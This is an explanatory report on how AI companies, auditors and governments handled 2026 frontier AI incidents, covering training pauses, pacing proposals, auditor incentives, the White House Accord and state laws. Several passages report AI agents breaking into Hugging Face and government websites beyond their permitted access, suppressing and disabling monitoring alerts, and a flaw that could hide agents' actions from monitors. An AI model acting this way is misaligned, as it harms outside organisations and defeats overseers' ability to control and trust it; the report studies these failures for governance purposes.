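The two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total. In Gan's model of three equal rivals, setting OpenAI's whole programme back by 25 days would lower the company's chance of winning the commercial prize by a little over one percentage point. That could be worth billions of dollars if the prize is as large as investors hope. But the true delay was probably shorter, because other work continued and OpenAI could use some of the idle computing power to test its defences. Astra began reaching customers on 3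 September, 16 days after OpenAI announced the August pause.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei writes that his company, Anthropic, has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz partly agrees. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders cannot easily see.

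### How long disclosure took

Hugging Face announced the July break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were probably responsible. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, and OpenAI traced it to its agents on the 20th. In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that some signals could have triggered an earlier response. If the agents had attacked a company with weaker security, the discovery might have taken much longer.

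Anthropic disclosed its incidents in July, up to three months after the earliest of them. Late detection may explain the delay better than concealment does, but the practical effect on an organisation with an intruder in its systems is much the same either way.

OpenAI was also slow to tell the Australian government that its models had reached government websites, including the portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. According to the Russian technology site The Geek, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and admitted that the company's response had been inadequate. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity after a broad review of its models' activity since July.

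OpenAI was also slow to report that it had restarted training, which it did on 1 October and announced on 23 October. A rival that had promised to hold back for as long as OpenAI did would have waited 22 days longer than it needed to. The rival might not mind if it was using the time for repairs, but few companies would keep such a promise twice. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint that depends on a rival's conduct breaks down when news of that conduct arrives this slowly compared with the lead a company can build in secret.

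### Calls to slow down together

In July, employees of AI companies called for joint restraint in a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. In September, Amodei took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up.

He gave two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, which had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. He also thought that agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could cause a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents might be able to take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

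Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Current models misbehave in ways worth studying. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it well. This is a much longer delay than any company has accepted alone.

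His plan has three parts. Each company would give embedded outside evaluators access like an employee's, so they could check what it does and report incidents. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He did not want to wait for legislation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as arguing that, in the meantime, companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards".

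Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development, and Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan, and that Anthropic had already filed draft papers for its share offering. Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, implying that the industry did not need to slow down together and citing Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Meta's delay shows only that it held back one model, which is not enough to establish that each company can be trusted to delay its own dangerous models and that a common limit would therefore add little. It also does not show that Meta would delay a model that it considers safe and others do not.

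Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's warning about commercial pressure but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow it. A limit on all developers could preserve that lead. An interest in staying ahead is a good reason not to let the leading company write the terms, but it does not make the proposal wrong, since a slowdown can work only if the leader takes part.

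By November, Amodei was asking for a law that would include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and rules on pacing. He said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily and hoped to formalise them. He also called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. OpenAI's call for common thresholds on 30 November was also a proposal, so the companies were still discussing joint limits at the end of the month.

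### Whether the evaluators arrived

Anthropic unilaterally committed to working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei wrote in November that this work had begun. Altman promised in September that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has.

METR and the research group Redwood Research carried out a pilot review at OpenAI earlier in 2026. On 22 October they reported several new weaknesses in the company's internal systems, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes. The review shows why outside access is valuable, since OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring to catch a model that misbehaves. But it falls short of Altman's promise of evaluators working permanently at the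 company, who could check the repairs and notice if training restarted early.

Neither pledge gives the evaluators power to stop anything. They could report that a company had broken its promise to pause, and competitors, staff or governments would then have to decide how to respond.

### Conscience or damage control

One can read these actions as evidence that developers take serious risk to others into account, since a company that cared only about this quarter's sales would have done less. Anthropic restricted Mythos, and OpenAI restricted Astra, without waiting for either model to cause a disaster after public release. OpenAI's August pause was partly a response to test results. Both companies accepted lasting burdens on their research after incidents that, in Amodei's account, hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage.

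Amodei describes a commercial reason for this behaviour, which he calls a "race to the top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times. The effect could be real, since researchers are scarce and can choose where to work. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead other companies. He also objects that Anthropic's example encourages rivals to race towards more powerful AI as well as better practices.

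The training pauses could be explained by self-interest alone. They came after models had accessed systems they should not have, lasted days or weeks, and ended when the company that imposed them was satisfied. OpenAI had left some tool-using runs unmonitored until outsiders had suffered a break-in. By September official investigations were also under way, so a company might have paused to reassure regulators and customers. A company that considered only its own losses could easily decide that 11 days of repairs would cost less than another break-in.

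Self-interest seems enough to explain the training pauses. The limits on hacking features suggest some concern for outsiders as well, but they are not conclusive, because an attack carried out with Astra would have damaged OpenAI's reputation and brought lawsuits. Stronger evidence would be a company that paused work or withheld a model for many months, while a close rival kept competing, over a danger that fell mostly on outsiders. None of these cases comes close to that. The training pauses were short, and Anthropic, according to Gadinis, believed it was ahead when it withheld Mythos.

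The public record is also incomplete. Companies may have cancelled dangerous training runs in private, and other risks may have gone unnoticed. OpenAI found many of its incidents only because the break-in at Hugging Face made it review what its models had been doing. A developer that never did such a review would have fewer incidents to report and fewer reasons to pause, so it might look safer to outsiders than developers that did.

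## Outside auditors and the White House Accord

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each decided for themselves when their repairs were good enough to resume work. An external auditor could give a second opinion by checking whether a company's controls exist and work. How trustworthy that opinion is depends partly on who hires the auditor, an effect economists have tested at factories in India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

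The state of Gujarat required its more polluting factories to undergo regular environmental audits. Each factory chose a licensed audit firm, agreed on a fee and paid it. The firm measured the factory's pollution and reported the readings to the state regulator, which could order the factory to close.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tried a different arrangement in a two-year experiment. They took 473 plants and picked about half of them at random. The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. For the plants they picked, the researchers changed four things:

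- A lottery decided which auditor went to which plant.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
- Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot in the air), but independent measurements showed that 59% did.

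Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to pass a reading that should have failed. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants assigned to them by lottery. So the false reports under the old system came largely from the firms' incentives, and much less from incompetence or a few dishonest firms.

The plants with the new auditors also cut their pollution by about a fifth of the typical spread between plants (0.21 standard deviations). Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which were most at risk once the regulator received accurate figures. Better auditing helped because the regulator read the reports and had power over the plants.

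Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so their results cannot show how much each one contributed. For example, the lottery might have done little without the repeat measurements. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* describes how the researchers took the findings to Indian agencies and the US Environmental Protection Agency. Gujarat's regulator began assigning auditors at random in 2015.

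### Why a hired auditor goes easy on the client

An example with invented figures shows how an auditor can profit from softening a report. An audit firm earns $1 million a year from a client and expects to keep the client for ten years, so the relationship is worth $10 million. A harsh report carries a 30% chance of losing the client, which costs the firm $3 million on average. A softened report carries a 2% chance of being discovered and causing a scandal that costs the firm $50 million in other business, or $1 million on average. The firm therefore saves an average of $2 million by softening the report.

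The Gujarat reforms changed both costs in this calculation. If repeat measurements raise the chance of discovery from 2% to 10%, softening a report costs the auditor an expected $5 million, and honesty becomes cheaper. If a lottery assigns the auditor and a pool pays the fee, the client has no contract to take away, so honesty costs the auditor nothing and is cheaper even at a 2% chance of discovery.

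Letting a company choose its auditor also distorts the result when every auditor is honest. Suppose five auditors would honestly estimate that an AI company's monitoring catches 70%, 80%, 85%, 90% and 95% of dangerous actions. A company that knows their reputations will hire the fifth auditor and publish 95%, whereas choosing the auditor by lottery would give 84% on average. A rule against dishonest auditors would not change this.

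An auditor with a valuable reputation is harder to pressure. Gujarat's audit firms did routine work that few people heard about, whereas a firm that certified a frontier developer shortly before a disaster would become widely known for it. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has said it does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. It still depends on developers for access, and they can choose a different evaluator next time.

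### What an AI auditor would measure

Two teams that measure emissions from the same chimney should get roughly the same number, and the law sets the limit, so a repeat measurement can expose a false report. AI has no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is, and two competent evaluators can disagree about whether a model could help someone build a weapon. If a second evaluator reaches a harsher conclusion, the first might have been lenient or might just have used different methods.

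An auditor can check some facts about an AI company, such as whether it monitors every training run in which models use tools, whether its supposedly offline environments can reach the internet, and how many employees can copy a model's weights. A second team could repeat these checks and would probably notice if the first had faked them. The Gujarat results should apply fairly well here, since the auditor has the same reason to please the client and can be caught by a second visit. They apply less well to judgements about whether a model is safe to release.

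A company can have working controls and still run too much risk. In the chemical industry, auditors certified that Responsible Care's members had management systems, but researchers found no clear effect on emissions.

Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on AI auditors. There are too few frontier developers to repeat the Gujarat design. If three of six companies were assigned auditors and three hired their own, there would be only 20 ways to draw the groups, so all three companies in the first group would outperform all three in the second by luck one time in 20. Researchers could instead randomise the auditors by planting known faults in a test system, recruiting many evaluators to inspect it, and randomly varying whether the system's owner chooses and pays them. That would show whether evaluators overlook more faults when the owner chooses and pays them, but not how they would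 treat a client worth millions of dollars a year.

### What the six companies signed

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence gives outside auditors a part in American policy on frontier AI. Six company leaders signed it with Trump on 29 September 2026: Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and xAI's Elon Musk. The text takes up one page, with the signatures on another. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces nearly all of it, under the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company promises "four layers of controls and audits":

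1. Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also keep models from hacking into technical systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
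4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved in the other layers, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The words about hacking respond to that summer's break-ins. Infosecurity Magazine connects them to testing incidents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. They accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and said they would take these steps whether or not a law required it.

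Zuckerberg welcomed the commitment of "every major American lab", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. This is a slight exaggeration, because Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, though both train their own models and signed the earlier White House pledges. The libertarian Cato Institute also supported the accord. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but cautions that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI open.

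The accord is more specific than the 2023 pledges about who inside a company should be responsible for safety. The earlier pledges did not require a board committee or a standing auditor. If the six companies follow the accord, their directors will find it harder to claim that they weren't told about a problem.

### What the text leaves open

The accord sets no penalty for a company that ignores it. It also doesn't require anyone to publish an audit, so a company could keep a damning report private. Nor does it limit how fast companies develop AI systems, which is why it would not slow the race in Gan's model.

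The accord also leaves the choice of auditor open. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it neither creates a common, government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single method of testing. One signatory could keep the promise by giving a research group months of access to its systems, and another by paying a consultancy to read its policy documents.

The auditor also checks only whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. A developer that planned to monitor half of its internal agents, and did so, would pass. In Gujarat, by contrast, the auditor compared the plant with a limit that the plant had not set.

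The government could still use some existing powers. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) head the White House's "Super Intelligence Force". The FTC can sue companies for deceiving the public, so a signatory that advertised an independent audit it never had might face a case, even though the accord is voluntary. A company that fell short of the accord but made no public claims would be much harder to pursue.

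### The December deadlines

On 3 December members of the task force met the six companies and announced the accord's first deadlines. The White House now listed SpaceX in place of xAI. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing its internal controls. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and each will "aim to" have its independent board committee meet to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted by CNA.

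Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that the companies must deliver roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity risks by the end of the year. He points out that the December deadline covers only hiring an auditor, and that there is no deadline for finishing an audit or having the safeguards fully in place. As of 4 December, none of the six appeared to have publicly named its auditor.

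Oddly, each company is due to hire its auditor a month before it has to settle the minimum standards that the auditor would presumably check. The board committees could hold their first review by the end of January without an audit report to read. The White House may have wanted auditors in place early so that they could advise on the standards, but they would then be checking rules they had helped to write.

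A similar problem affects more ambitious plans. OpenAI had published a blueprint for a federal framework that included third-party audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint's list of duties is "really a sequence with unstated prerequisites", and counts the audits among the requirements that depend on them. An audit needs at least a standard to apply, evidence to examine and people able to examine it, but a company can hire an auditor by December 31 without any of these.

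Faisal also reports that the task force and the companies will now communicate through the Frontier Model Forum. This could help the six companies agree on common standards, since the forum already publishes guidance on safety frameworks. It also puts the industry's association between the government and each company. Nvidia and xAI were not members of the forum when Amazon and Meta joined in 2024.

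### The accord beside the Gujarat reforms

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, reformed system | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | A lottery | The company |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | Presumably the company |
| Who checks the auditor | Nobody routinely | Independent staff, at a random sample of plants | Nobody named |
| Who must see the report | The state regulator | The state regulator | A committee of the company's board |
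| What a bad report can lead to | An order to close | An order to close | Whatever the board decides |

The accord resembles the old Gujarat system that produced the false reports, but it is weaker in one respect. The Gujarat reports went to a regulator with power over the plant, while under the accord the recipient with the power to act is a board committee. At Meta, Zuckerberg has enough votes to replace the directors on that committee.

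This comparison may be too harsh on the board committee. An auditor who reports to independent directors has less reason to please the executives whose work it is checking. American finance relies on this idea. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after its auditor had approved misleading accounts. Congress then made independent directors responsible for hiring the auditors of listed companies, banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the same clients, and created a public board to inspect the audit firms, though companies still pay for their own audits. The accord also uses a board committee, but it doesn't give the committee the choice of auditor, restrict other business between auditor and client, or provide for anyone to inspect the auditors.

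The federal government also does some testing, which could serve as a check on the auditors. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let the government test powerful models. Government testers don't depend on the developer for their next contract, and if they found a serious flaw that a company's auditor had missed, the auditor would have to explain why. But taking part is voluntary, and outsiders would struggle to judge the tests. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August that the White House planned to share its framework for vetting models only with a select group of companies.

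The six companies could adopt most of the Gujarat reforms without waiting for a law. They could pay into a common fund, draw auditors by lot from a list they had all approved, and pay a second team to repeat a sample of each audit. This would cost little compared with what they spend on computing power. Secrecy is the harder problem, because an auditor assigned to OpenAI one year and Google the next would learn the secrets of both. Financial auditors handle a similar problem with confidentiality rules and separate teams. There are also few people who can do the work, and a lottery among three qualified groups would change little.

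A lottery would also stop a developer from choosing a stricter auditor than its rivals have, which some might want to do to prove how careful they are. Those developers could still pay for a voluntary audit on top of the assigned one.

### What the audit firms want

Desai (2026), who runs the auditing firm Schellman, argues in *Schellman CEO* that the accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may conduct them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Schellman sells accredited assessments of AI systems, so stricter requirements could bring it business.

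Her example is a developer that hires a firm to evaluate its safety controls. The firm agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report. If the firm helped to design the controls, it is evaluating its own work, and if the scope excluded the major risks, customers may take the report for a broader endorsement than it is. She wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, work to defined criteria, explain their methods, state in their reports what they left out, and submit to independent quality review.

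Desai also points out that neither model testers nor professional auditors are automatically qualified to do a whole AI audit. Testers understand how models behave and how someone might attack them, while auditors know how to examine evidence and internal controls. She cites a joint product from the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, and AIUC, a company that sets standards for AI agents and insures them. It combines a conventional examination of a company's data controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Quarterly tests suit a product that changes often, but they would be less useful for a model in training, which can become much more capable between tests.

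Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) also calls for rules for auditors. It argues that a credible audit market protects the public, and protects auditors who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't. Its writer, an auditor, has an obvious interest in this, but the concern about undercutting is reasonable. Where clients shop around, careful firms lose business because thorough audits cost more and are more likely to bring bad news.

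These proposals would deal with incompetent auditors and the most blatant conflicts of interest. Desai's list of standards covers qualifications, methods, disclosure and quality review, none of which changes who picks the auditor or pays the fee. Gujarat's auditors had licences, and they still passed plants that should have failed. Quality review comes closest to the Gujarat reforms, provided the reviewers repeat some of the tests rather than just read the auditor's paperwork. Accreditation could also do harm if it favoured established audit firms over research groups such as METR, which may know much more about how frontier models fail.

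### What evaluators can see

Most outside evaluators have mainly sent a model requests and studied its replies. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that this misses too much. An evaluator who can examine the model's internal calculations, or retrain it slightly, has a better chance of finding abilities that ordinary requests don't bring out. They also wanted evaluators to see the company's code, documentation, training data and internal test results.

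Developers have since given outside evaluators somewhat more access, on terms the developers set. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI let it read the model's written reasoning and answered a checklist of questions about the model's development, though METR had to take many of the answers on trust. METR deserves credit for disclosing that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had required the right to review and approve its report before publication. But a client that can block publication has even more power over its evaluator than Gujarat's factories had over their auditors.

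The 2026 pilot review by METR and Redwood Research went further into OpenAI's systems, and the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised could go further still. The accord does not specify whether its auditors should have that kind of access or which records a company must show them.

Access matters because most technical evidence about an AI system comes through the company that runs it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of AI models after training. Ansari judged that fifteen of them could be done with technology already in commercial use, but only if the company running the model cooperated. An uncooperative company could, for example, lie about which model it was running. The ratings are mostly one researcher's, although a second person rated seven of the twenty methods and gave exactly the same rating for five.

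An auditor can guard against this by choosing what to inspect. If it picks training runs at random from a complete list, pulls the logs itself and gives little notice, the company has to keep all its records in order because it doesn't know which ones the auditor will open. With the predefined set of documents in Google's proposal, a company would know in advance which ones to tidy up.

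## Company rules backed by law

An auditor's report changes little unless someone with power over the company has to act on it. Recent laws on frontier AI are meant to provide that power while letting companies write most of the detailed rules. Legislators have therefore seldom had to choose between pure self-regulation and full state control.

### A legal duty to follow your own framework

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is the law behind California's whistleblower protections and a clear case of co-regulation. It applies mainly to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. These companies must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover topics such as dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the security of model weights and the risks of using models inside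 the company.

SB 53 lets each developer set its own level of safety. If one company promises to test for weapons-related abilities every six months and another promises to do so once a year, a seven-month gap between tests puts only the first in breach. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group Midas Project, says the law requires little more than "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and honesty about it.

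A developer can also weaken its framework. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification, so outsiders may learn of the change after it takes effect. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and SB 53 would not have stopped it. But a company can no longer quietly ignore a promise that remains in its framework.

New York's RAISE Act began as a similar measure, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted, and its final version follows SB 53 closely. The European Union's AI Act is stricter because it requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks. Developers can show that they comply by signing and following a Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote after companies and others commented on drafts. Each signatory writes its own safety framework and sends it to the Commission's AI Office. Meta refused to sign in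 2025, but the Act still applies to it.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Much the same | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report without undue delay |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general, with a new oversight office | European Commission |
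| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties in August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

Under the European law, a company can be in breach just because its framework is too weak to control the risk. The Commission can use this to narrow the industry-society gap, if it has the expertise and the will. In most cases, California's attorney general can act only when a company fails to do what it chose to promise.

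The penalties also differ. California's is $1 million, which Anthropic would take in about every eight minutes at the rate of its third-quarter sales, while Europe's is 3% of yearly turnover, or about $2 billion for Anthropic at the same rate. If a company thought it had an even chance of being caught, one Californian penalty would justify spending $500,000 on compliance, and the European one would justify $1 billion. Several violations would raise the Californian figure, but probably not by much.

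Authorities can collect both kinds of fine for a skipped test or a false report, while the company still has money. The limit on what a company can pay therefore matters much less than it does with liability for a disaster. Neither California nor the Commission appears to have fined a frontier developer under these laws so far.

Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, filling a gap left by SB 53, which only makes developers describe how they use outside assessors. The Gujarat experiment suggests that how well the audits work will depend largely on who chooses and pays the auditors. Two California bills address this problem. AB 1405, as first drafted in 2025, would have made AI auditors register with the state and let people report misconduct by them. SB 813, in its first version, would have let the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models, and developers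 could have used certification as a defence in injury lawsuits. Such a defence might persuade companies to submit to outside rules, but it would also reduce their liability, and certifiers competing for clients would have the same reason as hired auditors to be lenient.

### An escape that hurts nobody

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. A loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. By Amodei's account, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face hurt nobody, so it would not count as a reportable loss of control.

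It might qualify under another, which requires a developer to report a model that deceives the developer to get around its monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could disagree about whether a hacking test that went wrong fits that description.

Before passing the law, the legislature limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. This change excludes many near misses. The legislature also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and made assessments of models used only inside a company confidential.

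The first prominent allegation under SB 53 came within six weeks. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI denied the claim. According to Fortune (2026), the group argued that even if the framework was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. A company that writes its own rule is also the first to interpret it, and if the wording is ambiguous, a judge may struggle to conclude that the company broke it.

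### When a broken promise is deception

Consumer law can apply to a company's safety promise even where no AI law does. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a company's statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The company cannot defend itself by arguing that the statement was voluntary.

If a developer advertises that it monitors all its internal agents but monitors only half, it has made a false statement about the present, which is a fairly easy case. A promise to pause at some threshold is a harder case if the developer later changes its mind, because the promise is deceptive mainly if the company never meant to keep it or continued to advertise it after dropping it. Wording such as "may consider" makes a case harder still.

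Consumer law on its own therefore gives companies a reason to promise less or to make their promises vague. SB 53 partly corrects this by requiring every large developer to publish a framework, but developers can still fill theirs with cautious phrases.

An FTC official confirmed on 30 September 2026 that the agency is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The investigation may not lead to a case. Even if the FTC brought a case and won, it generally could not fine a company for a first deception. It would obtain an order against the practice and could then seek fines if the company broke the order. The FTC's chairman also helps lead the White House task force, so he has a political interest in the success of the accord whose promises his agency might have to enforce.

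#### California's case against OpenAI

States have moved faster. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in in August, served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September and sued on 16 November. The legal grounds are public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its tests ran under strict controls and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs that its agents were getting out.

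California is asking a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). SB 53 allows only capped penalties, so the older, broader laws behind the suit could cost OpenAI far more. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has worked openly to fix the problem. No court has yet tested the allegations.

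CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes California's complaint as saying that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. If that is accurate, even an official with subpoena power had trouble learning about incidents inside the company.

Bonta took some of the evidence in his complaint from OpenAI's own publications, including an October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A developer that published less would have given him less to use, so cases like this could discourage disclosure. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by making the disclosures compulsory, or by lowering penalties for companies that report their own failures, as aviation regulators do for pilots.

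OpenAI faces other consumer cases about its chatbot. PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida sued in June under its Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and asked for up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General's Office accuses the company of falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. If a court counted each of 100,000 misled users as a violation, the penalty could reach $1 billion. At least eight states had brought similar suits by November. Consumer law fits these claims well because the alleged victims were customers. It would fit a catastrophe less well, since most of the victims would never have read the developer's promises.

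### How well governments do

Evidence that companies regulate themselves badly does not prove that governments would do better. In 1969, the economist Harold Demsetz objected to comparing real markets with an ideal alternative, and Zhang (2025) applies his objection to AI in *Nirvana AI Governance*. Zhang argues that governments lack technical expertise, handle information poorly and respond slowly to change. Companies' own efforts sometimes work, especially when users can see the improvement.

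But a fair comparison should also set an actual law against companies' actual frameworks, most of which scored poorly. Zhang's condition about visible improvements also leaves out most catastrophic risk, because an ordinary user cannot see whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon.

**Speed.** Critics who say government is too slow can point to the European Union. In July 2026 it postponed duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. It also postponed duties on AI built into regulated products by a year, to August 2028. It did this partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The bodies writing those standards rely heavily on industry experts, so the delay was not only a failure of government. The postponement did not cover the duties on general-purpose models, which let developers work out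 much of the detail.

SB 53 may also become outdated quickly, because its computing threshold is fixed in the statute. From 2027 a state department will recommend updates every year, but legislators have to pass them. A company's board can change its framework in a day. That speed is useful when a test becomes obsolete, but it also lets the board drop an expensive promise when a rival is catching up. This is partly why a law, which is slower to change, is a more credible commitment.

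Regulators do not have to know as much as developers to be useful. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators are better placed to judge whether a company's practices are adequate than to write detailed rules. The company would explain why its safeguards are good enough, and the regulator would look for flaws in the explanation. Finding them still takes skilled people. Bonta said in February that his office was "beefing up" its expertise through an AI oversight programme, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

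Governments can also demand too much. Zhang gives the example of China's 2023 rules for generative AI, which forbid so many outputs that they amount to a zero-risk standard. Zhang argues that this makes chatbots less likely to answer, which harms the public. A similar standard for frontier models would rule out nearly all of them, including some whose benefits exceed their risks.

Regulation is captured when it comes to serve the companies it governs. Large companies, for example, sometimes welcome rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. SB 53 does little to favor large companies in this way, since its heaviest duties start at $500 million in revenue. California's dependence on the industry is a bigger worry. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in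 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. This gives California a strong reason to go easy on AI companies, but it sued OpenAI anyway, which is some evidence that the industry has not captured it.

Colorado is a less encouraging case. xAI and the US Justice Department sued over its 2024 AI law, and before any court ruled, the state replaced it with one that relies mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the change removed many important safety and testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

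A Chinese developer with no business in California or Europe can ignore their rules, but it can ignore Anthropic's framework too. A state law at least binds the developers within its reach, including several leading ones headquartered in California. Foreign competition is a good argument for international agreements, but a rather weak one for letting domestic companies regulate themselves.

Overall, the record best supports the critics' objections to detailed technical rules. It gives less support to objections to a general duty to control catastrophic risk, under which the company chooses its methods and an official can reject them.

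### Whether companies may agree to slow down

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If several developers agreed to train their models more slowly, a court might see it as an agreement to restrict output. Customers or rivals harmed by it could claim three times their losses, and executives can go to prison for the clearest kinds of collusion.

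A good motive is not a reliable defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard the case of a professional society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The court refused to consider the argument, because a defendant cannot justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is bad. AI developers who said that racing was dangerous would be making a similar claim.

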